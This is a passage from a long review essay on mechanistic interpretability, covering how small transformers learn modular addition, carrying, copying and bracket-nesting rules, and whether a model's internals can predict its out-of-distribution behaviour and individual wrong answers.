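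A weighted version of this formula explained 95% of the variation in the network's logits. Nanda and colleagues found that removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the predictions much worse, while removing everything else improved them. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for any account of arithmetic in a large language model.

They also found that the trigonometric mechanism developed gradually before accuracy jumped. The network first memorized its training pairs. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, the mechanism grew while performance on withheld pairs stayed flat. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, then removed the memorized answers, and accuracy on the withheld pairs jumped.

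The same network therefore had two mechanisms at different times, and only the trigonometric one worked on the withheld pairs. This supports the idea that algorithms generalize better, but the mechanism that failed was memorization, which is much narrower than a heuristic ensemble. The test was also fairly easy, because the withheld pairs were new combinations of numbers the network had already seen in training. Each number appears as the first operand in about 34 training pairs, so a set of narrow rules might have handled the withheld pairs too.

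The procedure also does not work for any other modulus. 100 + 50 is 53 modulo 97, but the network's circles close after 113 steps, and nothing in its input can change that. The network also has no token for 113 or any larger number. It has learned a general algorithm only in the sense that it gets nearly all of its task's 12,769 valid inputs right.

### Narrow rules inside the algorithm

Other researchers found that some networks do modular addition differently, for example by averaging the two numbers' positions on a circle instead of adding their angles. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that these methods are versions of one method, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem.

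The exact theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. Suppose we add modulo 91, which is 7 × 13. If the answer leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, because no other number from 0 to 90 fits both. The networks use a looser method that also works for a prime modulus like 113. Each neuron responds to a group of similar answers that includes the right one. The other answers vary from group to group, so the right answer gets the most support.

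In the best-understood general algorithm in a neural network, each neuron applies a partial rule and the contributions add up, which is very close to how the rules in a bag of heuristics combine. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons in Llama3-8B that respond to remainders, and such neurons would fit into that algorithm with little change.

McCracken and colleagues also explain why networks use several frequencies when one would be enough in principle. With a single frequency and a modulus of 113, the right answer scores 1 and its closest rival scores 0.998, so a tiny error in the calculation could change the answer. They prove that m randomly chosen frequencies put the right answer ahead by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

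m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

where n is the modulus. For an even chance (ρ = 0.5) and δ = 0.1, this requires four frequencies when n is 113 and eight when n is 10,000. The proof assumes that each neuron follows a single wave. In networks trained with many different moduli, the number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of n, as the theory predicts.

Two 2026 papers extend these findings to other tasks and kinds of network. *The Discrete-Log Clock* examines multiplication modulo a prime. Earlier researchers had found a confusing mixture of all frequencies for this task because they analysed the numbers in their usual order. The paper instead orders them as successive powers of a single number, so that multiplying two of them means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is the second power and 6 is the third,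 2 × 6 is the fifth power, which is 5. With this ordering, the researchers found a few clean frequencies in the network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* reports a similar trigonometric method in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures.

The multiplication result is a reason for caution in research on heuristics, because a mechanism can look like a set of unrelated rules when researchers describe it in the wrong terms.

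### Networks that carry

Ordinary addition is a harder test, because numbers can always get longer. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that adds five-digit numbers. For most digits of the answer, the model combines three pieces of information: the sum of the digits in that column, whether the next column to the right carries or adds up to 9, and whether the column after that carries.

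The network therefore looks two columns ahead, one more than Baeumel and colleagues propose for language models. It can handle 45 + 55 = 100 but should fail on 445 + 555 = 1,000, where the carry from the units has to pass through two columns that each add up to 9. Quirke and Barez predicted this failure from their analysis and then confirmed it by experiment.

The mechanism also gives a good estimate of how often the network fails. If the network applied this rule to every digit, it would get about 1.35% of random five-digit sums wrong. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, rebuilt the network and counted 12,621 errors in a million sums, or 1.26%. This comparison assumes that the test sums had random digits.

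Training on more long carries didn't fix the one-layer network, but adding a second layer did. Quirke and colleagues trained models with two or more layers on addition, subtraction or both, and made long carries and other rare cases more common in the training data. Of their 46 models, 29 made fewer than ten errors per million problems.

They describe the method for addition as follows. Each column gets the label 1 if its digits add up to 10 or more, 0 if they add up to 8 or less, and U, for uncertain, if they add up to 9. A units column that adds up to 9 gets 0, because nothing can carry into it. To resolve a U, the model takes the label of the next column to the right, and repeats this until it reaches a 0 or a 1. In 248 + 352, the tens column is labeled U and the units column 1, so the hundreds column receives a carry and the answer starts with 6. In 248 + 351, the units column is labeled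 0, so there is no carry and the answer starts with 5.

An automated search found the components for this method in all 27 accurate models that can add. In one five-digit model, keeping 48 of 152 components preserved 94% of the original accuracy, whereas keeping a random 48 preserved none. Only four models underwent more thorough tests of the carry mechanism itself.

Even here, the same design doesn't reliably produce the same accuracy. Two six-digit subtraction models that differed only in their random seed made 2 and 3,889 errors per million. One of the models that both adds and subtracts uses a heuristic alongside its exact procedure. When the first digit of a problem is 8 or 9, the model leans towards a positive answer before processing the second number, and this is usually but not always right.

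### The same procedure on longer sums

Quirke and colleagues trained and tested each model at a single length, so their results don't show whether the carry procedure extends to longer numbers. Kruthoff (2024) tested this in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, using small models trained on three-digit sums.

His two-layer models were perfect at that length, and their parts had clearly separate jobs. The first layer adds the digits in each column, attention in the second layer decides where a carry is needed, and the last MLP adds the carry. When he switched off that MLP, digits that didn't need a carry mostly stayed correct, but those that did were exactly one too low in at least 86% of cases.

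Models trained in the same way, with room in the input for longer numbers, got only 10 to 15% of six-digit sums right. One model that Kruthoff examined closely had all the parts of the carry procedure about halfway through training, and its accuracy on six-digit sums was relatively high at that point. It lost this ability with more training on three-digit sums.

Kruthoff then added 100 six-digit sums to the training data, and the new models became almost perfect at six digits. For the model taken from halfway through training, 500 such sums were enough to raise accuracy to 94%, with only tiny changes to its weights. This isn't length generalization, because the training data now includes six-digit sums. But 100 examples are far too few to teach addition from scratch, so the models had evidently learned most of what they needed from short sums and lacked only a way to apply it to the extra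 columns. Kruthoff concedes in a footnote that the procedure isn't strictly an algorithm, because it doesn't extend to longer numbers without such examples.

He also looked for the same carry procedure in three 7-billion-parameter language models. In one of them, Llemma, switching off two attention heads cut accuracy on four-digit sums from 87% to 30%. This is weak evidence for the procedure, since any method of addition would depend on heads that bring the digits together.

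### Copying without knowing the content

Some mechanisms seem much less tied to particular inputs. An induction head, for example, is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If a text contains "A B" and later "A", the head predicts "B", whatever A and B are.

The induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer, which adds to each token's vector a record of the token before it. The vector for B therefore records that B followed A. When A appears again, the induction head finds the position with that record and copies B. A one-layer network can't do this because it has no earlier layer to add the record.

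In *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) trained small transformers on sequences in which a random segment of 10 to 19 tokens appears twice. They tested the networks on repeated segments of 25 tokens and made the common and rare tokens equally frequent. The one-layer network learned only which tokens were common. The two-layer network did the same at first, but after about 2,000 training steps it learned to copy and did well on both the familiar and the altered sequences.

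This happened only when the training data was varied. When Song and colleagues drew the repeated segments from a pool of fewer than 740, the network didn't learn the copying rule within 20,000 steps, and with small pools it memorized the segments. This matches Li and Webb's finding that varied data shifts a network from shortcuts towards rules. But the altered sequences used the same 64 tokens as the training data, so the experiment didn't test whether the network can copy a token it has never seen.

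The experiments with large language models come closer to that. Song and colleagues gave eight models short tasks, such as working out which of two people receives something, or assigning objects to categories after a few examples. In one version, arbitrary symbols replaced the names or category labels. The models did reasonably well with the symbols, but switching off 50 induction heads made them much worse at this version while doing little harm on the ordinary ones.

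They suggest that models answer ordinary prompts from memory and need induction heads for unfamiliar ones. This makes sense for categories, since a model has already learned that tennis is a sport. It is less convincing for the task with two people, because a model can't have memorized who receives a gift in a made-up sentence. Other heads may handle ordinary names.

The contrast also disappears in longer maths problems, which the models solved by writing out the steps. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after removing 250 heads.

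| Model | Names and objects | Intact | Without induction heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | Ordinary | 59 | 1 | 50 |
| Llama2-70B | Symbols | 87 | 10 | 76 |
| Llama3-70B | Ordinary | 89 | 51 | 87 |
| Llama3-70B | Symbols | 96 | 51 | 94 |

Induction heads matter a lot here with both familiar and unfamiliar names, probably because the model has to copy its own intermediate results. The problems with symbols came from only 12 templates, so the higher scores on them don't mean that symbols help. Together, the experiments are good evidence that models need induction heads to reuse what is in the prompt, including unfamiliar symbols, but they don't show that a model with these heads will succeed on unfamiliar inputs in general.

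### The right rule with occasional mistakes

A network can also apply a rule unreliably to inputs that the rule covers. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) studies a task that requires only one bit of memory. The input is a list of instructions to write, ignore or read, each followed by a 0 or a 1. After "read", the model must repeat the bit that followed the most recent "write". For "write 1, ignore 0, ignore 0, read", the answer is 1.

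The paper proves that a small transformer can represent this rule, but transformers trained on the task still made sporadic errors when retrieving a bit over a long distance. The paper offers two theoretical reasons for this, both related to numerical precision.

One is that attention spreads out over a long text. An attention head gives each earlier token a score and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. Suppose the right token scores g points higher than each of n other tokens. Its share is then

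e^g / (e^g + n)

If g is 5, the right token gets 75% of the attention among 50 others, but only 13% among 1,000. The head still ranks the right token highest, but most of what it copies comes from the others.

A head that attends only to the highest-scoring token would avoid this problem, but it has to distinguish the latest "write" from earlier ones by position alone. Two nearby tokens can have such similar position signals that a small error makes the head attend to the wrong one. Induction heads could fail in the same way in a long text with many near matches.

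Models that do addition also show signs of limited precision. Quirke and colleagues found that the internal signals for "carry" and "no carry" were closer together in models trained on 10- to 13-digit numbers than in models trained on shorter ones. They think the algorithm is the same but has to fit more columns into the same range of values. The carry errors in *The Shape of Addition* fit this explanation, since they cluster in cases where the carry is borderline.

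The flip-flop experiments date from 2023, and their error rates may not apply to current models. In Pai and Xian's 2026 experiment, gpt-oss-120b often kept track of four large numbers, which is much more information than the single bit in the flip-flop task. But it wrote the numbers out again at each step, which kept them nearby in the text.

### Type of mechanism, range or precision?

A fair comparison would train two networks on the same data, one that learns a heuristic ensemble and one that learns a general algorithm, and test both on the same unfamiliar inputs. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. The nearest substitutes compare the modular addition network before and after grokking, and the one-layer adder with the two-layer adder. In both cases the network with the more complete mechanism did better, but only on inputs of the same length and kind as those in training.

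Kruthoff's models are more informative about unfamiliar inputs. They had a carry procedure that he could break down into steps, but they still got at least 85% of the longer sums wrong. A small number of examples at the new length fixed this. The range of inputs a mechanism has learned to handle therefore explains this failure better than the type of mechanism does. The same is true of the one-layer adder, whose procedure works until a carry has to travel across more digits than it covers.

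Precision explains why a model that usually applies the right rule makes scattered mistakes, and why these become more common as the text gets longer or the candidates get closer together. It is a poor explanation for a drop from perfect accuracy at three digits to 15% or less at six, especially since 100 examples can reverse the drop.

The type of mechanism still matters because it affects how many sums the model can cover. A memorized pair covers one sum, a rule about last digits covers 1% of them, and the three-label carry method could in principle cover sums of any length. But training on short numbers does nothing to make a network's version of that method work on longer ones. If we found a carry circuit in Llama3-8B instead of a bag of heuristics, we would have better reason to trust its answers to sums with long runs of 9s, but little more reason to trust it with numbers longer than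 any in its training data.

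## Can internals reveal which rule a model will follow on new inputs?

Copies of a model trained on the same data can score the same on the usual test but behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random starting weights of a small classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

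All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new examples similar to their training data. They differed far more on the sentence pairs from *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, where relying on shared words gives the wrong answer. On pairs that only swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

One trained model is therefore weak evidence about how other models of its kind generalize. This also matters for research on mechanisms, because most circuit studies examine a single model, often at a single point in its training, as Biderman and colleagues point out.

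Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found a way to sort such copies using only familiar data. They took the weights of two copies, A and B, and blended them:

blend = α × A + (1 − α) × B

As α goes from 0 to 1, the blend changes gradually from B into A. When both copies did well on the word-overlap pairs, or both did badly, the blends worked about as well on familiar data as the originals, but when one did well and the other badly, the blends between them had higher error. Juneja and colleagues grouped the copies by the height of this error barrier, and a copy's group predicted its score on the word-overlap pairs well.

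Both groups used heuristics. The copies that did better on word overlap tended to make a subtler mistake. They assumed that a sentence implies every clause in it, for example that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" implies "The artist slept". The method also requires comparing copies with one another, so it can't classify a single model in isolation.

### How training data decide the rule

In some cases the training data are enough to predict the rule. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into questions such as "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?". A model can do this by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front (the linear rule) or by moving the main clause's auxiliary (the hierarchical rule, which is correct in English). Both rules gave the right answer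 for every question in the training data.

For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the linear rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", and the hierarchical rule produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?".

In some versions of the training data, the models also had to copy statements unchanged. These statements could include clauses that interrupt the main clause, such as "who doesn't sing". All 50 training runs failed to learn the hierarchical rule when the training data contained no such clauses. When every copied statement contained one, the runs strongly favoured the hierarchical rule. Accuracy on familiar questions was 100% in every case.

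When the copied statements were a mixture, some runs settled on one rule and scored either 0% or 100% on the unfamiliar questions. In other runs, the score on unfamiliar questions kept swinging during training, so it depended on when training stopped, even though accuracy on familiar questions stayed steady.

The variety of sentence structures in the copied statements also affected what the models learned. With fewer than five structures, the models handled only those they had seen. With five to 20, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, the models reliably committed to a rule. But when most of the data favoured the linear rule, variety made the models commit to that rule. Varied data therefore encourage a model to learn a general rule, which may not be the right one.

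### Counting brackets or nesting them

If the same data can lead to either rule, we have to look for differences between the trained models. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's internal activity on familiar inputs can reveal which rule it will follow on unfamiliar ones. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets.

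To check a string, we can read it from left to right and track its depth, the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing brackets. The counting rule accepts a string if the depth ends at 0. The nesting rule also requires that the depth never falls below 0, so that every closing bracket matches an earlier opening bracket.

The counting rule accepts the string `())(()` because it has three brackets of each kind. The nesting rule rejects it because the third bracket has no opening bracket to match. The string's depth goes 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, falling below zero at that bracket. The table compares these two rules with a cruder third rule, which accepts any string that starts with an opening bracket.

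| String | Kind | Counting | Nesting | First symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | Familiar | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| `((()()` | Familiar | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| `)()())` | Familiar | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| `())(()` | OOD | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| `)(())(` | OOD | Accept | Reject | Reject |

Half of the training strings satisfied both the counting and nesting rules, and half satisfied neither, so a model could classify them all correctly by learning either rule. The out-of-distribution test used 1,000 strings that had equal counts but broke the nesting rule. The models had one, two or three layers and varied in number of attention heads and strength of weight decay, with 15 training runs for each combination. All of them reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training.

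On the out-of-distribution strings, 66 models accepted everything, as the counting rule does. Another 28 rejected at least 90% of the strings, but only three rejected them all. Li and colleagues describe the models as clustering around systematic rules, and the clustering is clearest for the counting rule. They count a model as settled on one of the two rules if its rejection rate stayed at or below 20% or at or above 80%, and only 53% of the models met that standard.

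No one-layer model learned the nesting rule, two-layer models tended towards it, and three-layer models varied most. Changing only the random starting weights or only the order of the training data could shift a model's OOD score by more than 90 percentage points.

A model that passes this test may not follow the nesting rule on longer strings, because the test strings were no longer than those in training. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise? (2025)* warns against inferring too much from one out-of-distribution test. It compared a language model's scores on several such tests during fine-tuning and found that scores on two tests could rise together or move in opposite directions.

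### A heuristic that acts only on unfamiliar strings

Eighteen of the bracket models gave nearly identical answers on the OOD strings, and those answers followed the first-symbol rule. Their score of about 55% is what we would expect from a model that always applies this rule, though it could be mistaken for guessing. Among 20-symbol strings with equal counts, one in 11 is correctly nested, and all of those start with an opening bracket. After the researchers removed them, 55% of the remaining strings started with a closing bracket.

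The same models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. Following the first-symbol rule there would have given about 75% accuracy, because the rule accepts half of the invalid strings. The models must therefore have used another method on familiar strings and followed the first-symbol rule only on unfamiliar ones.

Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from early training, and that the model learned to suppress it on familiar data but not elsewhere. Two findings support this. Many one-layer models that ended up counting had earlier given OOD answers that matched the first-symbol rule. The rule also persisted only in one-layer models trained without weight decay (18 of 30), which fits the idea that weight decay removes unneeded circuits. The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* had already suggested that trained models might carry such vestigial features.

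They did not find the circuit. A leftover rule could also stay active all the time without changing the model's answers on familiar inputs. Suppose a model gives a string 1 point if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and −5 points if it doesn't. The model then adds 2 points if the first bracket is an opening one, subtracts 2 if it is a closing one, and accepts any string with a positive total.

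| String | Kind | Counts | First symbol | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | Familiar | 1 | 2 | 3 | Accept |
| `((()()` | Familiar | −5 | 2 | −3 | Reject |
| `)()())` | Familiar | −5 | −2 | −7 | Reject |
| `())(()` | OOD | 1 | 2 | 3 | Accept |
| `)(())(` | OOD | 1 | −2 | −1 | Reject |

This model gets every familiar string right and follows the first-symbol rule on every out-of-distribution string. On familiar data, a string with equal counts always starts with an opening bracket, so conflicts between the two parts of the score never change the answer.

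Either version is a problem for anyone who lists a model's heuristics using only familiar inputs. If we switched off the first-symbol rule in this example, accuracy on familiar strings would stay at 100%, so we would probably leave the rule off the list. We might notice the rule in the model's activations, but we would have little reason to think it mattered.

Nikankin and colleagues selected the neurons in their catalogue of Llama3-8B's arithmetic heuristics by their effect on familiar problems, so the catalogue could miss a rule that takes over only on unfamiliar sums. The neurons for that rule could be among those whose activations they replaced with averages, and the circuit's high faithfulness on familiar sums wouldn't reveal the omission.

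It is unclear how likely this is in a large model. Developers usually train language models with weight decay, and every one-layer bracket model trained this way ended up counting. Nikankin and colleagues also found no sign that Pythia-6.9B had started with a different method of arithmetic, although they too looked only at familiar problems.

### Attention heads that track nesting

Li and colleagues tried to predict which models would follow the nesting rule by looking at where each attention head attends at the end of a familiar string, where the model gives its answer. In some models, a head separated positions with negative depth from the others. They counted a head as hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position.

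One of the two main types, the violation-detecting head, attends most to positions with negative depth, such as the third bracket in `())(()`. The other, the sign-matching head, does this only if the string also ends at a negative depth. Otherwise, it attends most to the remaining positions. `())(()` ends at depth 0, so a sign-matching head would attend most to the other five brackets.

Among the two- and three-layer models with at least one hierarchical head, 96% rejected more than half of the OOD strings. But 32% of the models that rejected more than half had no such head. One reason may be that a transformer can also check nesting with almost uniform attention, as earlier researchers had shown.

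The researchers also tested three predictors on held-out models. The table shows the probability that each predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen non-nesting model, where guessing gives 0.5. For the last column, they trained each predictor without any models that had the same depth and weight decay as the test model.

| Predictor | Settings seen before | New settings |
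|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If we already know which rule similar models followed, we can predict a new model's rule better from its training settings than from these internal signs. The internal signs help when the settings are new, although 0.73 still leaves a lot of room for error.

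The second row gives reason to doubt that the forecast depends on understanding the heads. The general statistics measure things like how much attention falls on the last tenth of the string, and none of them refers to nesting. Yet they predicted the rule at least as well as the heads the researchers had interpreted.

### The same test on questions

Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on 79 models that turn statements into questions, trained with Qin and colleagues' procedure. These models are larger, with six layers and about 19 million parameters, and differ essentially only in their random seeds. Li and colleagues searched the first three layers for a head that attends to the main auxiliary just before the model writes the question. They found such a head in 59 of the 79 models.

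Of these 59 models, 76% generalized hierarchically, and those models made up 85% of all that did. That works out to about 45 of the 59 models with the head, compared with about 8 of the 20 without it. The association is real but modest. Forecasts based on the head would be right for about 72% of the models, compared with 67% for always predicting the hierarchical rule.

The test used to identify the head may explain why the head isn't a better guide. In every familiar question, the main auxiliary is also the first auxiliary, so a head that just attends to the first auxiliary would pass, even though it fits the linear rule. The bracket heads don't have this problem, because the depth falls below zero in many of the familiar strings, and a head has to pick out the positions where this happens.

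### Switching the heads off

The presence of an attention head can predict which rule a model will follow even if the head doesn't help the model follow it. To test whether the bracket models relied on their hierarchical heads, Li and colleagues forced every head to attend equally to all earlier symbols. Models with violation-detecting heads then rejected fewer OOD strings, as we would expect if those heads help to enforce nesting. But models with sign-matching heads rejected more, so those heads had apparently made the models less likely to follow the rule that their presence predicted. Switching off one head at a time gave the same pattern, with weaker effects.

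This result depends on how the researchers classified the heads. The suppression appears when they classify heads by their behaviour on OOD strings. When they classify them by their behaviour on familiar strings, as a forecast requires, ablation tends to make models of both types less hierarchical. Part of the reason is that 25% of the heads that match signs on familiar strings become violation detectors on OOD strings. So the finding that predictive heads can suppress a rule is sound, but it applies less clearly to the heads used to make the forecast.

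In the question-forming models, switching off the predictive heads changed the OOD score by less than one percentage point on average, so these heads don't seem to affect whether the models follow the rule.

Li and colleagues also compared how ablation affected accuracy on familiar and OOD bracket strings. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, while accuracy on OOD strings often changed a great deal. The correlation between the two effects was just 0.24, so they shared about 6% of their variation. A weak correlation is partly to be expected, since effects that are nearly all close to zero are unlikely to correlate strongly with anything.

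Ablation may have had so little effect on the familiar strings because a head that attends equally to every symbol can still measure the balance of opening and closing brackets, which is enough to classify all of those strings. Li and colleagues suggest more generally that models have backup circuits that compensate for damage on familiar data but become unreliable elsewhere. They conclude that an ablation that has no effect is weak evidence against a proposed mechanism. Similarly, if switching off a neuron has no effect on three-digit sums, we can't assume that it has no effect on six-digit ones.

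### Prediction without causes

Li and colleagues argue that we can understand a model well enough to predict its behaviour without knowing which parts cause that behaviour. An attention pattern may be a side effect of learning the nesting rule and still be a useful sign that the model has learned it, just as a falling barometer predicts a storm without causing one. They compare such predictions to the tolerances that engineers give for an instrument so that users know where it may fail.

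They also point out that several explanations often fit the result of the same causal intervention, and that a component that controls behaviour on one set of inputs may not control it on another. Forecasts about unseen inputs avoid some of these problems because we can check them by running the model on those inputs. The two approaches can be combined, since causal features can also serve as predictors.

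The main weakness of this approach is that it relies on comparing internal measurements with later behavior across many models. Li and colleagues could do this because they had hundreds of comparable models and knew which rules to look for. Nobody has hundreds of retrained copies of Llama3-8B, or a short list of rules that it might follow on unfamiliar sums. Li and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and add that random variation and individual attention heads probably matter less in larger models.

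Internal signs are also hard to use in practice, because researchers have to run the OOD test on many models to learn which signs go with which rule. Once they have the test, running it on one more model is easier than inspecting that model's attention heads. Internal signs are most useful when we don't know what unfamiliar inputs a model will meet, but then it is hard to know which signs to look for.

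A causal explanation of a single model can predict where that model will fail. Quirke and Barez did this for their one-layer adder without comparing it with a population of other networks. But they could do so only because they had a nearly complete account of its mechanism, which nobody has for a large language model.

Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, combine circuits with comparisons between models. They studied image classifiers that have to recognize the same kinds of object in different visual styles. For each model, they extracted the circuit for each class in each style and measured how similar the circuits were:

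score = average similarity within a class − average similarity between classes

If a model's circuits for each class, such as "dog", have an average similarity of 0.8 across styles, and its circuits for different classes have an average similarity of 0.3, the model scores 0.5. A high score means that the model uses much the same circuit for a class in every style and different circuits for different classes.

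Across 48 models, the ranking by this score correlated at 0.88 with the ranking by OOD accuracy. The best of three measures that compare activations instead of circuits reached 0.58. This is a strong result, but the 48 models combined four architectures with different training methods, so some of the ranking could reflect differences visible without looking inside the models. In the bracket experiment, such differences predicted the rule better than the internal signs did.

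Banerjee and colleagues also prove that their ranking becomes correct as the number of sampled styles grows. However, the proof assumes that models with higher OOD accuracy always have higher scores, which is most of what we want to know. Even if this is true, the score only ranks models and doesn't identify which rule a model will follow on a particular input.

For a single model, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) proposes using interpretations to design harder tests. Its example is a translation model that may choose grammatical gender from a person's profession or from gender directly. Both explanations can be reproducible on familiar data, so researchers need inputs where the two explanations lead to different predictions.

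In the bracket task, two strings are enough to distinguish the three rules. The counting rule accepts both `)(` and `())(()`, the nesting rule rejects both, and the first-symbol rule accepts only the second. A tester who considered only counting and nesting might try `)(` alone, see the model reject it, and conclude that the model had learned the nesting rule when it had learned the first-symbol rule.

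## Can internals tell which individual answers will be wrong?

If a model's accuracy falls from 96% to 91% when the prompts change, its users know that more answers are wrong, but not which ones. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the wrong answers from the internals of one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They altered the prompts for each of five tasks in two ways. The changes included adding typos, switching to another language and rephrasing the template.

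They could not check what Llama's training text contained, so they call a prompt out-of-distribution if it differs from the prompts on which they studied the model's method but can still be solved by that method. They also chose alterations that lowered the model's accuracy, so the results don't describe alterations in general.

Each method they compared gives every answer a score, which should be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. They graded the methods by AUC-ROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong answers score 0.6 and 0.3. The right answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUC-ROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect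 method gives 1.

The simplest existing method uses the probability the model assigns to its own answer. Another trains a linear probe on the model's internal activations, often at the last token of the prompt, to tell right answers from wrong ones. Neither method requires knowing how the model solves the task.

### Checking one step of a known solution

The new method, counterfactual simulation, does require this knowledge. One of the five tasks uses prompts such as "Does the following item cost between $5 and $9? Item: $7." A model can check whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound, and say "yes" only if both are true.

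Huang and colleagues took this account from earlier research and looked for where Llama stores the result of each check. They ran the model on pairs of familiar prompts that it answered correctly and searched its internal activity for directions that carry the result. If a direction is correct, swapping the values along it between two runs changes the answer as the account predicts. They found the lower-bound check around layers 8 to 10 and the upper-bound check around layers 11 and 12, both at the whole-number part of the item's price.

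Now suppose the model answers "yes" to an altered prompt, "Does the item cost b/t $5 && $9?!! Item: $7." If it used the known solution, this run should hold the value "true" for the lower-bound check. To find out, we take a verified prompt, meaning a familiar one that the model answers correctly, in which the item costs $3 and the bounds are again $5 and $9. Its lower-bound check is false, its upper-bound check is true, and the answer is "no". We then build a mixed activity vector:

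new activity = verified run's activity outside the directions + altered run's activity along them

This should change the lower-bound check to "true" and the answer to "yes". If the answer stays "no", the altered run didn't contain a usable "true", and its own "yes" probably didn't come from that check.

One verified prompt isn't enough, because other features of that prompt also affect the answer, so the researchers repeat the swap with many verified prompts. The score is the share of swaps that produce the expected answer. If 18 out of 20 do, the score is 0.9. They test the upper-bound check the same way.

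The method requires us to know which value to expect, and we can work that out from either the prompt or the model's answer. If we work out both checks from the prompt, we already know whether the model's answer is right. But if we rely on the model's answer, we can miss a mistake in the check. A model that wrongly computes that $3 is above $5 would answer "yes", carry a clear "true" into the verified prompts and get a high score.

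Huang and colleagues also propose value probing, a method that takes less compute. They train a linear classifier to read the result of a check from the same directions, and use the classifier's confidence as the score. A run in which the classifier gives "true" a probability of 99% scores higher than one in which it gives 55%. Neither method needs examples of wrong answers to predict correctness, which is useful when mistakes are rare.

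### How well the scores separate right from wrong

The table shows AUC-ROC for five of the ten alterations. The second column gives the model's accuracy, in percent, on the familiar and the altered prompts. In the name task, the model reads a sentence that mentions two people, one of them twice, and has to name the person mentioned only once. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects.

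| Task and alteration | Accuracy | Model's own probability | Probe at last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, lira sign instead of dollar sign | 96 → 91 | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Prices, typos | 96 → 80 | 0.777 | 0.840 | 0.875 |
| Names, rephrased | 98 → 71 | 0.650 | 0.444 | 0.815 |
| MMLU, new labels for the options | 65 → 60 | 0.707 | 0.784 | 0.765 |
| MMLU, misleading extra option | 65 → 55 | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

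On the familiar price prompts, the probe at the last token scored 0.955, compared with 0.907 for counterfactual simulation. When the prompts used a new currency sign, the probe's score fell to 0.627. It had evidently learned to rely on something that correlates with right answers on the familiar prompts but not on the others. On the rephrased name task, the probe did worse than guessing.

Huang and colleagues report that counterfactual simulation improves on earlier methods by 13.84% on average. Its average AUC-ROC over the ten alterations is 0.862, compared with 0.723 for the best single earlier method, the model's own probability. The reported figure is therefore a difference of about 14 points, or a relative gain of about 19%. If we pick the best earlier method separately for each alteration, their average rises to 0.798 and the gain shrinks to six points. This suggests that much of the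 gain comes from reliability, because some earlier method usually does fairly well but we can't know in advance which one.

The clearest evidence for reliability comes from a task in which the model names the country of a city. The researchers began the prompt with two examples from a single country and varied that country. With Vietnamese examples, the model was 89% accurate, and its own probability separated right from wrong answers with a score of 0.903. With examples from Suriname, accuracy was 72% and the score fell to 0.693, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93 in both cases. So the model's confidence was least informative where it made the most mistakes. (The paper's main results list 78% accuracy next to the Suriname scores, but according to its appendix that is the figure for Panama.)

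Counterfactual simulation is weak on MMLU, where it scored 0.785 on familiar questions, below the 0.810 of the model's own probability. The researchers explain that questions about algebra and international law share only their multiple-choice format. The one step they could check was how the model selects a position in the list of options, and a model can do that perfectly while getting the algebra wrong. They conclude that causal methods don't beat confidence scores on MMLU, but counterfactual simulation did better, at 0.810 against 0.770, when they added a fifth option that read "The correct answer is A". This may be because the extra option disturbs the selection step, which is the part of the mechanism they understood.

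### Is it the causal location that matters?

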